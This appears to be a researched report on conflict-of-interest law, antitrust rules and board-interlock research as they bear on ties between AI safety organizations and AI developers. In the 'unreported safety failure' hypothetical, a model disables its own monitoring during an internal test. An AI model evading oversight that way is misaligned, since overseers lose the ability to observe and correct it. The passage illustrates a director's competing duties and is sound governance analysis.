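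The 2025 amendments also make it harder to challenge a director's independence at companies listed on a stock exchange. If the board has determined that a director meets the exchange's independence rules, the law presumes that the director has no conflict in any deal they are not a party to. Only "substantial and particularized facts" can overcome this presumption. The presumption would start to matter for Anthropic's directors once the company's shares are listed. Under another clause, nomination by someone with a stake in the deal does not by itself prove a conflict.

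The amendments took effect on March 25, 2025, and also apply to earlier deals, except where a court case was already pending on or before February 17, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). Opponents challenged them on constitutional grounds, and those challenges were still pending about a year after the law passed, according to JD Supra's *SECurities in a SECond Alert*.

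Without a safe harbor, how strictly a court reviews a decision depends largely on how many directors have a conflict. Delaware's courts normally presume that directors acted honestly and on good information, and they uphold any rational decision. They drop this presumption if a majority of the directors who made the decision had a conflict or lacked independence. Those directors then have to prove that the process and the price were fair, not just that they honestly believed so. One shared director on a board of seven would not usually trigger this stricter review.

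### Friends, colleagues and donors

Delaware's best-known decision on non-financial ties concerned the software company Oracle. In January 2001, four of its directors sold shares, including the chief executive, Larry Ellison, who sold more than $894 million worth. Oracle then missed its forecast, and the share price fell 21 percent in a day. Shareholders alleged insider trading and sued on the company's behalf. Oracle asked two new directors, Hector Garcia-Molina and Joseph Grundfest, to decide whether the case should continue.

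The two men looked like good choices. They had joined the board after the sales. With their lawyers, they interviewed seventy witnesses and produced a 1,110-page report that recommended dropping the case. They offered to give up their $250-an-hour pay if the court thought it compromised them. Both were tenured professors at Stanford University, so none of the accused could threaten their jobs.

Leo Strine, the judge in *In re Oracle Corp. Derivative Litigation* (2003), refused to end the case because the defendants had ties to Stanford too. Michael Boskin, one of the four defendants, was a Stanford professor who had taught Grundfest. Another, Donald Lucas, had given the university $4.1 million and chaired a family foundation that had given $11.7 million. Ellison's medical foundation had paid or pledged nearly $10 million, and he had been discussing a scholarship programme with a proposed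 budget of $170 million. The committee's report had disclosed only a few of these connections.

Oracle's committee argued that directors lose their independence only when someone dominates and controls them. Strine responded with the example of two wealthy brothers on the same board. Neither needs the other's money, but he wrote that nobody sensible would let one investigate the other. He added that "Homo sapiens is not merely homo economicus" and that directors also care about friendship, collegiality and their standing in the institutions they belong to.

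Strine did not find that the professors were biased or that anyone had traded illegally. In 2004 he ruled for Ellison and Oracle's finance chief on the insider-trading claims. The committee may therefore have been right, but its members had been in no position to convince the court.

Many AI safety organizations resemble Stanford in this story, since they depend on donors and employ people who know the developers' staff socially. Their employees may be less secure than the Stanford professors, who had tenure at a university that could have survived Ellison's anger. A small nonprofit might have to lay off staff if two or three donors stopped giving.

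Still, courts do not treat every gift as disqualifying. Strine listed earlier cases in which courts found that university presidents were not independent after gifts of $10 million and $25 million, and one in which a gift of over $1 million was not disqualifying. He admitted that the decisions were inconsistent. The burden of proof also mattered a great deal, because Oracle's committee had to prove its independence. In most lawsuits, shareholders must prove that directors were not independent, and the 2025 presumption makes that even harder at listed companies.

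### Charities and the attorney general

Many safety organizations are charities, and American courts mostly hold a charity's directors to the same standards as a company's. In the influential case *Stern v. Lucy Webb Hayes National Training School* (1974), patients sued over how Sibley Hospital in Washington handled its money. The hospital had kept large sums in accounts that paid little or no interest, some of them at banks where its trustees held senior posts. The federal judge, Gerhard Gesell, found no conspiracy, but held that the trustees had failed to supervise the hospital's money.

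Gesell also ruled that trustees must tell their colleagues in advance if the hospital is about to do business with an organization in which they have a substantial interest or hold a position such as director. They must explain any significant reason the deal might be bad for the hospital, and otherwise stay out of the decision. These rules cover an unpaid director who serves on both boards. Gesell awarded no damages and removed nobody, but ordered the trustees to disclose their links to financial institutions.

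Three sections of California's Corporations Code cover the subject for charities incorporated in the state. Section 5231 requires directors to act in good faith, in what they believe to be the charity's best interests, and with reasonable care. Section 5233 covers deals in which a director has a material financial interest. The board must normally know about that interest, approve the deal without counting the director's vote, find that it is fair, and conclude after a reasonable investigation that the charity could not have got better terms elsewhere.

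Section 5234 covers deals between two organizations that share a director who has no such financial interest. The deal stands if the board knows about the shared director and approves it in good faith without needing that director's vote, or if its terms are just and reasonable. The board does not have to look for better terms. California is therefore stricter with a director who owns the developer's shares than with one who is devoted to its success, although Strine's reasoning suggests that devotion can bias a person just as much.

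Sections 5233 and 5234 apply only to transactions, and many safety organizations evaluate developers without having a contract with them. If a charity grades a developer from public documents and one of the charity's directors asks for a more lenient grade, there is no transaction for the board to approve. Only the general duty in section 5231 applies, and a plaintiff would have to show that the director was not acting in good faith for the charity.

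Very few people could bring that case. The state attorney general is the main enforcer, and in California the charity itself, its directors and officers, and people whom the attorney general authorizes can also sue. Donors and readers of a charity's reports generally cannot sue over its directors' conflicts, and it was unusual that the patients in *Stern* got a hearing. Attorneys general can be forceful, as those of California and Delaware were over OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, but one seems very unlikely to open an investigation because a safety rating seemed half a grade too generous.

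Other countries regulate conflicts earlier. Australian charities must take reasonable steps to ensure that their directors disclose perceived conflicts as well as actual ones, according to Better Boards. In the United Kingdom, section 175 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to avoid any situation in which their interests might conflict with the company's, expressly including conflicts between two duties. A British director offered a second seat must therefore consider possible conflicts before accepting. Directors without a conflict can authorize the arrangement, but in a charitable company they may do so only if its constitution allows it.

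The British approach makes the board consider a conflict before anything is at stake, when saying no is easier. Its weakness is that the directors have to authorize the second role before they know what secrets it will involve.

### An unreported safety failure

Imagine an engineer named Ruth who is a director of an evaluator in Delaware. She also advises a developer for a fee, under a contract that requires her to keep the developer's secrets. In March, at the developer's office, she learns that a new model disabled its own monitoring during an internal test. The developer has told no one outside the company. In June, the evaluator's board meets to approve a report that describes the model as safe to release.

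Ruth's fee gives her a conflict of interest, so the evaluator's board should know about her advisory post. Her knowledge of the failure creates a conflict between her duty to the evaluator and her promise to the developer. In March she can probably keep quiet without breaching any duty, because the evaluator's board is not considering anything about the model. In June the board is relying on a conclusion that she has strong reason to doubt, and every option she has carries a drawback.

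| What Ruth does in June | Candour towards the evaluator | Confidentiality towards the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the failure | Kept | Broken |
| Stays silent and votes | Broken | Kept |
| Leaves the room without giving a reason | Doubtful: the board still lacks the fact | Probably kept |
| Warns that she knows something she cannot share | Doubtful: the board gets a warning without facts | Doubtful: the warning reveals that something is wrong |
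| Gets the developer's permission, then describes the failure | Kept | Kept |

Leaving the room stops Ruth from swaying the vote. But Dearlove and Barrett warn that when the problem is what a director knows, a court may treat abstaining as much the same as sitting silently through the discussion. They conclude that a person who owes fiduciary duties (legal duties of loyalty and care) to two organizations may sometimes be unable to satisfy both.

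The evaluator might agree in advance that Ruth may step aside without ever explaining why, but Dearlove and Barrett doubt that such an agreement would be valid for a corporation's director, because it would limit the duty of loyalty. The developer has more freedom because it can waive its own right to confidentiality. Its contract with Ruth could allow her to tell the evaluator about serious safety failures, which would prevent most of the conflict.

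Dearlove and Barrett recommend that contracts of this kind let the company's board stop information sharing if it is no longer in the company's interest. That is sensible protection for an ordinary business. In Ruth's case, it would let the developer cut off information just when it had something embarrassing to hide, so the evaluator should resist it.

### Where the law stops

If Ruth swapped her roles, becoming a director of the developer and an adviser to the evaluator, her legal position would be nearly reversed, even though she would know the same fact and the same people. She would owe the developer a director's loyalty and the evaluator only what her contract required. A typical advisory contract does not require an adviser to volunteer another organization's secrets.

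The duty of loyalty binds directors, officers and some advisers, such as lawyers and people with authority to act on the organization's behalf. Most technical advisers and board observers owe only what they have agreed to. A safety organization that wants candour from its advisers has to require it in their contracts. Few of the current ties between safety organizations and developers are board seats, so the duty often binds a person to only one of the two organizations.

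The duty of loyalty also protects the organization, and the public only indirectly. If Ruth kept silent and the evaluator published a misleading report, the evaluator could sue her. A hospital that bought the model because of that report could not sue her for disloyalty, because she owed the hospital no duty of loyalty.

Public benefit corporations don't fill this gap. In 2024, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told Time that this status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Directors may legally put safety ahead of profit, but Israel knew of no way for the public to sue them if they didn't. He added that even the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects owe fiduciary duties to the shareholders.

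The duty of loyalty can even work against the public. An evaluator's director might honestly believe that a gentler report would preserve access to future models, and that this access would do more for safety than one harsh finding. A court would probably accept that as a good-faith judgment about how to serve the evaluator's mission, but the model's users would know less about its flaws.

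## Does antitrust law forbid these shared seats?

Antitrust law usually does not forbid these shared seats. Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars one person from being a director or officer of two competing companies, and a safety organization rarely competes with a developer. Where section 8 does apply, it is stricter than the duty of loyalty. In Delaware, an informed vote by directors without a conflict can protect many deals from loyalty claims, but no vote can authorize a seat that section 8 forbids.

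### The elements of section 8

Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 15*, a shared seat is illegal only if all of these are true:

- The same person serves both corporations at the same time, as a director or as an officer chosen by the board.
- Both corporations do business in commerce, and neither is a bank or trust company.
- They compete, so that an agreement between them to stop competing would violate antitrust law.
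- Each has capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly, its net worth) above a threshold that changes every year.

The Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which shares enforcement with the Department of Justice, set that threshold at $54,402,000 for 2026.

In 1990 Congress added three exemptions for companies that barely compete. They depend on a company's "competitive sales", meaning its yearly revenue from products and services that compete with the other company's. A shared seat is legal if either company's competitive sales are below $5,440,200 (the 2026 figure) or below 2 percent of its own total sales. It is also legal if competitive sales are below 4 percent of total sales at both companies.

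A director who was eligible when elected may also stay for a one-year grace period after a change in either company's business makes the seat illegal.

Nobody has to prove that a forbidden seat did any harm, because section 8 is meant, as a federal appeals court wrote in *TRW v. FTC* (1981), "to nip in the bud incipient antitrust violations". The *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), which the U.S. Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed in a lawsuit over OpenAI, quotes this passage.

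### Does it cover only publicly traded companies?

Meyer (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *AI is exposing awkward ties on Meta and Microsoft boards* that section 8 applies only to publicly traded corporations, not to startups such as OpenAI. His example was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who left Apple's board in 2009 once the two companies were competing in smartphones.

The statute applies to private companies as well as public ones. It covers "any two corporations" that meet its conditions, and a private company can easily be worth more than $54 million. The government has also enforced it against private companies. In December 2024, the Chinese technology group Tencent removed two directors from the board of Epic Games, a privately held games company, after the Justice Department scrutinized the arrangement.

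Meyer may still have been right that some startups are exempt, because a young company often sells too little to exceed the competitive-sales threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic passed that threshold long ago.

The text of section 8 does not exempt nonprofits, so it could in principle cover an incorporated charity. Whether it does depends on whether the charity competes with the developer and how much it sells.

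### A safety nonprofit and a developer

Suppose a research nonprofit shares a director with a developer. The nonprofit is funded by grants and gives its reports away, while the developer sells models, so the two don't compete in the ordinary sense.

A lawyer could argue that a safety nonprofit and an AI developer compete for engineers, since an agreement between two employers not to recruit each other's staff can violate antitrust law. But the exemptions are based only on revenue from products and services. A nonprofit that sells nothing has no competitive sales, so the shared seat is legal, even if the nonprofit's main work is evaluating that developer.

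The same reasoning applies to Holden Karnofsky's years on OpenAI's board while he ran Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy made grants and did not compete with OpenAI for customers.

### An evaluator and a developer that both sell testing

Section 8 becomes more relevant when an evaluator charges for its work and a developer sells a similar service. In this invented example, both companies are above the net-worth threshold:

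| | Evaluator | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly sales | $40 million | $10 billion |
| Sales of competing tests | $30 million | $100 million |
| Competing tests as a share of total sales | 75 percent | 1 percent |

The two companies compete for three-quarters of the evaluator's business, and a shared director would know both companies' prices. The seat is still legal because testing is under 2 percent of the developer's sales. The developer would keep this exemption until it sold $200 million of tests a year. Large developers could therefore share directors with much smaller evaluators that compete with them, and many evaluators are probably below the net-worth threshold anyway.

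More often, the developer is the evaluator's customer, and section 8 does not cover customers and suppliers. If OpenAI bought security tests from Zico Kolter's company, Gray Swan, the purchase would not make the two companies competitors.

### One funder with people at two rival developers

Section 8 refers to one person on two boards, so a funder might hope to avoid it by placing a different employee on each. Courts have closed much of this gap with a theory called deputization, which treats the funder itself as serving on both boards if the employees are acting for it.

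In *Blau v. Lehman* (1962), a securities case, the Supreme Court wrote that the investment bank Lehman Brothers would be a director of the oil company Tide Water if it had deputized its partner to do a director's work "not for himself but for Lehman". In *Reading v. Oaktree* (2003), a federal court in New York accepted similar reasoning under section 8. It warned that companies could otherwise avoid liability by sending agents to the boards of competing businesses.

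Whether a director is a deputy depends on the facts. One who takes instructions from the funder and reports back to it looks much more like a deputy than one who follows the Delaware rule in *Phillips v. Insituform*, under which directors owe no special duty to whoever nominated them.

Open Philanthropy's seats at OpenAI and Anthropic resemble this pattern but were probably legal. Karnofsky's seat came with a grant, which is some evidence that he represented Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser got his seat at least partly on Jaan Tallinn's recommendation, which is some evidence that he did not. It is unclear whether Karnofsky's and Muehlhauser's terms overlapped. If they did, it was in 2021, when Anthropic was new and had no model on sale, so the exemption for small competitive sales would almost certainly have applied.

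Today a funder with deputies on both companies' boards would be in a more difficult position, even if it had a good motive, such as wanting both developers to delay a dangerous model. If its two directors arranged a joint delay, they would be doing what section 8 is designed to prevent, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can violate antitrust law. Each director could still argue for a delay on their own board.

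### Hoffman, Templeton and the observer seats

The best-known section 8 dispute in AI involves OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest early investor. Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist, joined Microsoft's board in 2017. He also sat on OpenAI's board from March 2018 to March 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The agencies' statement repeats the lawsuit's allegation that the overlap began in March 2017.

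Meyer reports that Hoffman left OpenAI's board because he wanted to invest in companies that used its technology. When he announced the move, Hoffman also mentioned Inflection AI, a startup he had co-founded. Leaving OpenAI ended one overlap, but he remained on Microsoft's board with ties to another competitor, because Inflection's assistant, Pi, competed with Microsoft's Copilot.

Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft vice president, joined OpenAI's board as a non-voting observer at the end of November 2023, after Sam Altman's dismissal and return that month. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were reportedly examining the arrangement. Press reports that summer said Apple would also get an observer seat, but Apple never took one.

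Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who left its board in 2018, sued the company in August 2024. That November he added a section 8 claim over Hoffman and Templeton, and his AI company, xAI, joined the case. The *Second Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that Copilot competes with ChatGPT and that Templeton attended as Microsoft's agent. It also applies the deputization theory to Hoffman, who was a partner at the venture firm Greylock while he sat on both boards. No court has found that Hoffman or Templeton broke the law.

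Hoffman might have a good defence under the one-year grace period. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and he left about four months later. If the companies became competitors only with ChatGPT's release, he left within the grace period. xAI could reply that both companies were already selling access to AI models before then. Templeton's case depends more on whether section 8 covers observers.

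### What the agencies argued

The FTC and the Justice Department filed their statement on January 10, 2025. They took no position on the facts but asked the court not to weaken section 8 in two ways.

The agencies first argued that calling someone an observer does not exempt them from the law, because an observer can still hear a competitor's plans, and section 8 is meant in part to prevent that exchange of information. The statement is less clear about when the law covers observers. In one passage, the agencies write that a person "cannot evade liability" by serving as an observer. In the next, they write that an observer "may be" a director "in certain circumstances", such as when a company sends one to a meeting that its own director could not lawfully attend. The more cautious wording seems closer to the cases they cite, which concern agents placed on competitors' boards.

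The law firm Cadwalader read the statement as the FTC's unanimous position that observers should face the same prohibitions as directors. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected only to a separate argument about the FTC Act, a broader law against unfair competition. Ferguson, a Republican, became the FTC's chair later that month, so support for this view about observers extended beyond the outgoing Democratic majority.

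The agencies also argued that resigning does not automatically end a section 8 claim. In *TRW*, the director had resigned and sworn to avoid such seats in future, but the appeals court still allowed the case to continue. The agencies added that a company might keep a competitor's secrets after the director left, which could harm competition for as long as the secrets stayed sensitive. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Disconnecting Companies* (2025), the agencies' position on resignation was a change, because they had historically let a resignation settle such cases.

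### How the court ruled

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the section 8 claim on March 4, 2025, without deciding whether an observer counts as a director. She dismissed it because Hoffman had left OpenAI's board well over a year before the claim, and Templeton had left four months before it. Musk's side relied on *United States v. W. T. Grant* (1953), in which a director resigned just after the government sued, and the Supreme Court held that this did not automatically end the case. The judge replied that this rule applies only if the director was still serving when the case began, and that here "[t]here was no claim to moot." *TRW* was closer to Musk's situation, because the FTC had filed that complaint after the director resigned, but she held that later Supreme Court decisions prevented her from following it.

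Musk's side could have succeeded by showing that the shared seats were likely to return. It offered interviews in which Hoffman sounded unhappy about leaving, but the judge found them insufficient. She did not discuss the agencies' point about secrets that a company keeps.

The ruling makes it hard for a private plaintiff to get an injunction over a seat that a director has already given up. It probably matters less to the FTC, because the U.S. Code lets the commission bring a complaint against anyone who "is violating or has violated" section 8, including for past seats. But the order the Code describes would require a company to stop the violation and remove the director, and a resignation has already done most of that.

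xAI pleaded the claim again in May 2025, asking for triple damages as well as an injunction. A claim for past losses does not depend on the seat returning, though xAI would have to show that the arrangement had cost it something. Musk lost the trial of his main claims in May 2026, when a jury found that he had sued too late, as Fortune (2026) reported.

After the trial, the judge remarked that there was "a lot of competition" in AI, according to *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026). Swift thought evidence of competition would make Musk's antitrust claims harder to prove. That is probably true of claims that OpenAI and Microsoft suppressed competition, but the same evidence could help xAI under section 8, where it has to show that the two companies compete. In July 2026 the judge appointed a mediator for the antitrust claims (MLex, *US judge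 appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI*, 2026).

### Competition and safety oversight

Section 8 protects competition between companies, which benefits customers through lower prices and better products. Courts have sometimes described its purpose more broadly. In *Protectoseal v. Barancik* (1973), a federal appeals court wrote that section 8 also reflects a public interest in avoiding "a potential conflict of interest". But section 8 addresses such conflicts only when the two companies compete, and an evaluator's most serious conflicts of interest involve the developers it evaluates.

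The FTC Act goes somewhat further, since the FTC can use it against arrangements that fall just outside section 8, but it too concerns unfair methods of competition. A developer might conceivably complain that a shared director had given a rival an unfair advantage by winning it a better safety rating than it deserved. A hospital or school that relied on the rating would have a much weaker antitrust argument, because its complaint would be that the model was unsafe, not that competition was harmed.

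Section 8 by itself does not forbid any of the confirmed current ties between safety organizations and developers, because none is a shared directorship. A developer could therefore truthfully report complying with section 8 even if its largest shareholder chaired the organization that rated its models.

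## What has research found about shared directors and the flow of information?

Several studies support the view that information and habits pass between ordinary companies through shared directors. Showing that a director caused a change in a company's behavior is harder, because boards choose their own directors. Two drug companies might appoint the same person because both need someone who understands clinical trials. If they later make similar decisions, the reason may be that they both sell drugs. Barone, Schivardi and Sette (2024) also point out in *Interlocking Directorates and Competition in Banking* that two companies that already intend to stop competing might appoint a shared director to help them do it.

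The most convincing studies use ties that began or ended for reasons unrelated to the companies' plans, such as a new law that forces directors to resign or a director's sudden death. If the companies then start to behave less alike, the shared director was probably part of the reason they had behaved similarly. Without such an event, researchers can check the timing, for example whether a practice reached the second company only after the two boards shared a director. This evidence is weaker, since a company may recruit a director because it wants to copy that director's other company.

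### Practices that spread from board to board

One of the best-known findings concerns the poison pill, a takeover defence that lets existing shareholders buy extra shares cheaply if an unwelcome bidder acquires a large stake. *Board Interlocks and Earnings Management Contagion* (Chiu, Teoh and Tian, 2010) summarises a 1991 study in which the sociologist Gerald Davis found that companies were more likely to adopt a pill if they shared directors with companies that had one. American boards were much more tightly connected then. Chu and Davis (2016) report that in 1974 more than 90 people each sat on five or more major corporate boards, but by 2012 only one person sat on five boards in the S&P 500. They warn that much of the older research may no longer apply.

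Poison pills were also public, so a company could have copied one from the newspapers. Backdating stock options is a better test because companies kept it secret. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Suppose the shares cost $20 last month and $30 today. A company that grants an option today but puts last month's date on it gives the executive a hidden discount of $10 a share.

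*Option Backdating and Board Interlocks* (Bizjak, Lemmon and Whitby, 2009) found that a company was more likely to begin backdating stock options if one of its directors also sat on the board of a company that had already done it. The increase was about a third of the average probability of backdating in the sample. If 3 percent of companies backdated, a shared director would add roughly one percentage point. Companies were also more likely to start when their directors received options themselves, so some of the people who could have stopped the practice may have gained from it.

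Bizjak and colleagues found that, besides shared directors, having the same auditor or being in the same area helped to explain which companies started backdating. Dechow, in *How Do Accounting Practices Spread*, found that a company's odds of backdating were 53 to 88 percent higher if its law firm had another client that backdated, on top of the effect of shared directors. Dechow hypothesizes that executives stopped seeing backdating as wrong once they learned from their lawyers that other companies did it. A lawyer has no vote on the board, so this result bears directly on advisory ties.

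Chiu and colleagues studied companies that manipulated their reported profits. They used 2,403 large American companies and a government list of those that had restated, or publicly corrected, their accounts. They then searched news reports and company filings to find out when each manipulation began. They counted a company as linked if it shared a director with another company that had started manipulating its profits in the same year or the two years before.

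A linked company had about a 2 percent chance of starting to manipulate its profits in a given year, compared with 1 percent for a company without such a link. This result depends on few cases, since only about 34 of the 118 manipulators had a link. The effect was several times stronger when the shared director chaired the audit committee, whose job is to catch this kind of manipulation.

Chiu and colleagues found no sign that the effect was strongest where the linked director was a recent hire. That pattern would be expected if companies that wanted to cheat had simply recruited directors who would let them. The effect did weaken when they allowed for the possibility that similar directors end up on similar boards. In the published version, *Board interlocks and earnings management contagion* (2013), the effect remains after controlling for the fixed characteristics of companies and directors.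 It is also stronger for accounting irregularities than for errors, as one would expect if directors were passing on a method or an attitude rather than being careless on every board.

### Caution can spread too

The same research also found some evidence in favor of shared directors. In the published version, a company was less likely to manipulate its profits if it shared a director with a company that did not manipulate its own. The 2010 draft found the same pattern, though the evidence for it was weaker than the evidence that manipulation spreads.

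Directors can also become more careful after a scandal. *Spillover effects of restatements on the financial reporting behavior of board-interlocked firms* followed directors of companies that had to restate their accounts. In the following year, the directors' other companies relied less on discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment. The reduction was larger when these directors sat on the other company's audit committee. Chiu and colleagues found that a company was more likely to restate its own accounts within two years of a linked company's restatement. Some of those restatements may have been part of the same clean-up rather than a sign that bad accounting was still spreading.

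These directors had good reason to be careful. Srinivasan, whom Chiu and colleagues cite, found that outside directors of companies that restated their accounts were more likely to lose their seats there and on other boards. A safety expert on a developer's board might likewise work harder to prevent an accident if it would damage their reputation. This is a guess, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that good practice spreads just because a board member knows about it.

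Most of the practices in these studies benefited the people who adopted them. Backdating enriched executives, manipulated profits made managers look successful, and a poison pill can protect managers from a buyer who might replace them. Delaying a model's release would cost a developer money and might let competitors overtake it. How quickly boards copied these practices is therefore a poor guide to whether they would copy an expensive one.

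### What happened when Italy banned shared bank directors

The strongest evidence that shared directors have causal effects comes from Italy. In December 2011, during the European debt crisis, a new government suddenly banned anyone from holding senior posts at two competing banks. People who held two had until the end of April 2012 to choose one. Only 138 of Italy's 7,066 bank directors held more than one post, but 125 of 604 banking groups had ties to another group.

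Barone and colleagues examined credit lines to 192,732 companies from 2011 to 2014. They classified a loan as affected if the lender shared directors with other banks in the same province and those banks together had at least 20 percent of the local market. They compared the rates the same borrower paid on affected and unaffected loans, and the rates the same bank charged in different provinces, since a bank could share directors with a competitor in one province but with none in another. A borrower in trouble or a bank short of money would not distort these comparisons, because the problem would affect both sets of loans.

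The ban lowered rates on the affected loans, relative to other loans, by an average of 0.14 percentage points over the next three years. By the end of that period the drop had reached 0.29 points. On a €1 million loan, the average drop would save a company about €1,400 a year and the final one about €2,900. The average rate was over 9 percent, so the effect was modest. Barone and colleagues treat 0.14 as a lower bound, because the ban may also have reduced rates on some of the loans they used for comparison. Their less strict methods gave estimates of up to 0.32 points.

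Barone and colleagues found that lending did not fall after Italy banned banks from sharing directors, as it might have if shared directors had helped banks learn which borrowers were reliable. Companies that had borrowed more from the linked banks went on to invest, hire and sell more. A follow-up study on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2020) found that Italy's major banks still had no shared directors at the end of 2019.

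Many of the branch employees who set these rates may not have known that their bank shared a director with a competitor. Barone and colleagues explain that headquarters could still influence them through pricing rules, lending targets and the cost of the funds each branch received. If an evaluator and a developer share a director, that director could similarly influence the researchers who test models, even if they never meet the director, because they work within a budget and priorities that the board approved.

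The drop in rates became statistically clear only in the fourth quarter after the ban. Banks may have needed time to renegotiate their loans, or the old understandings may have taken a while to break down. Someone who checked the rates soon after the directors resigned would have concluded that the ban had no effect.

### American rivals

Rivals in the United States often share directors. Barone and colleagues cite a count by Nili, who found that in 2016 about 27 percent of S&P 1500 companies had a director who also served on another board in the same narrow industry. They also describe three American studies whose results resemble their own:

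- Geng, Hau, Michaely and Nguyen (2021) used a change in corporate law that states adopted at different times. They found that shared directors reduced competition, especially between companies that spend heavily on research.
- Gopalan, Li and Zaldokas (2022) found that prices and profits rose when competing companies gained a shared director.
- Colombo (2022) found that two airlines offered less capacity and charged more when a director of each sat on the board of a third company that did not compete with them.

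Colombo's result is the most relevant to AI because the airlines had no director in common. Their directors met elsewhere, which section 8 of the Clayton Act does not normally forbid. The result supports Thépot's worry about indirect interlocks. People from safety organizations and developers also meet on other boards and at the same research centres. But airlines can profit from coordinating, while two people who both worry about AI risk may have nothing to gain from sharing a secret.

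Ties between companies in different industries look more beneficial. Barone and colleagues list studies that associate these ties with cheaper debt, more innovation and higher stock returns, probably because the directors bring useful information. A safety organization and a developer resemble companies in different industries in that they seldom compete. The comparison fails when the safety organization starts to evaluate the developer, because the companies in those studies were not responsible for evaluating each other.

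### Gifts to a director's charity

Many directors help run charities, and their companies sometimes donate to those charities. Cai, Xu and Yang (2016), in *Paying by Donating*, asked whether such gifts make independent directors less willing to challenge the chief executive. They found that chief executives earned 9.4 percent more on average at companies that made such gifts than at others. The difference was much larger when the charity had ties to the head of the committee that set executive pay. They also found suggestive evidence that chief executives were unlikely to lose their jobs for poor performance when the gifts were large or much of the board had ties to the charities.

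Part of a charity director's job is to raise money. Cai, Xu and Yang argue in a post for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that a company's gifts help with that job and so make the director less comfortable supervising the people who approve the gifts. This can happen even if the director receives none of the money personally. Strine had the same worry about the Stanford professors in the Oracle case.

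Higher pay at these companies does not prove that the gifts caused it. The link to the pay committee makes coincidence less likely, but Ofer (2025) points out in *Granting Favors* that Cai and colleagues did not check when each director had joined the charity. If a company had supported a museum for twenty years before the museum's president joined the company's board, the gifts would be poor evidence of a favour.

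Ofer checked those dates for 300 companies in the S&P 500 from 2014 to 2019, mostly using the tax filings of their charitable foundations. Half of the companies had donated to a charity with ties to one of their directors. In about half of these cases, the company had begun donating only after the director connected the two organizations. The charities of each of these directors received an average of $715,000 a year, about two and a half times what an S&P 500 director typically earned. These donations made up only 2.3 percent of the companies' visible giving.

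The true total is probably higher, because American companies don't have to disclose gifts they make directly. Ofer searched the websites and annual reports of charities with ties to 50 of the companies and found undisclosed gifts at 68 percent of them. Some of this giving may be innocent, since a director who knows a charity well can tell the company that it does good work.

Ofer's opening example is Ellen Futter, who was president of the American Museum of Natural History while she was a director of JPMorgan Chase and a member of its risk committee. The bank gave the museum more than $3 million during her time on the board. After the bank lost billions on risky trades in 2012, an activist shareholder group alleged that her potential conflicts of interest had contributed to the losses. The gifts show that she had a conflict, but not that it made her supervise the bank less carefully.

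The head of a safety nonprofit who sat on a developer's board would be in much the same position if the developer or its executives donated to the nonprofit. Even if the director owned no shares and received no fee, the nonprofit's staff might depend on the goodwill of the managers the director was supervising.

Companies also appear to give more to charities when a board member has power over the company. *Corporate Money in Politics*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that nonprofits with a politician on the board were over four times more likely to receive grants from corporate foundations than comparable nonprofits. If the politician was a member of Congress, a grant was more likely when they served on a committee that dealt with the company's business. A safety nonprofit whose director advises a regulator might therefore attract more money from developers,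 regardless of the quality of its research.

### When charities lobby for companies

The closest evidence on how a shared director affects a nonprofit's actions comes from Ahn, Houston and Kim (2020). *Hidden in Plain Sight* examines whether charities lobby for the interests of companies whose directors sit on their boards. According to CUHK Business School's *Hidden Conflict*, the study covered 385 American charities and 1,248 companies from 1999 to 2017. Charities with a company's director on the board spent 17 to 18 percent more on lobbying about issues that mattered to that company. The effect almost disappeared if the company itself did little lobbying.

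A charity might choose directors from companies that already agree with it. To deal with this, Ahn and colleagues followed the same pairs of charities and companies over time and used director turnover to see what changed when a tie began or ended. The later version in *Management Science*, which INFORMS announced in *New Study Reveals Corporate Directors on Charity Boards Drive Pro-Corporate Lobbying* (2025), also leaves out companies that donated to the charity. The result still holds, so the director seems to matter even when the company gives no money. Directors still choose when to leave, so this evidence is good but not as strong as evidence from a sudden ban.

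The charities also seem to have benefited. Those that lobbied for companies whose directors sat on their boards received 10 to 16 percent more in grants and donations than charities without such ties. Both sides may therefore have had a reason to continue the arrangement, even without an explicit agreement.

Many AI safety organizations try to influence legislation, so this finding applies to them fairly directly. Suppose a developer supports a bill because it requires safety tests that smaller competitors can't afford. If a safety nonprofit that shares a director with the developer spends more on lobbying for the bill, the director may have influenced that decision, but the nonprofit may also think the bill will save lives. Ahn and colleagues measured where charities spent their money and did not assess whether they were wrong to spend it there.

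### How much of this applies to AI safety

Nearly all of these studies concern pairs of companies, and the few on nonprofits deal with executive pay, donations and lobbying. None measures how gaining or losing a shared director affects a safety organization's findings. A director who sits on the boards of both an evaluator and a developer would probably carry information and attitudes between them, but the research gives no good estimate of how often this would change a published result, or in which direction.

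Most of the research is about shared directors, but none of the confirmed current ties between safety organizations and developers is a shared director. Dechow's research on law firms and Colombo's on airlines suggest that people can influence an organization without sitting on its board, but they don't show that an adviser to an evaluator has as much influence as a director would.

The board seats that safety funders' staff once held at OpenAI and Anthropic can't fill the gap. Luke Muehlhauser, for instance, chose to leave Anthropic's board. Any later change in how Open Philanthropy treated Anthropic might have come from his departure, from whatever led him to leave, or from Anthropic's rapid growth.

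AI safety is also a small field. Over five years, 30 safety organizations with the same yearly risks of misreporting as the companies in Chiu's study would produce one or two cases if none had ties to companies that misreport, and about three if all did. Chance could easily account for that difference, so a study of this size could miss a doubling of the risk.

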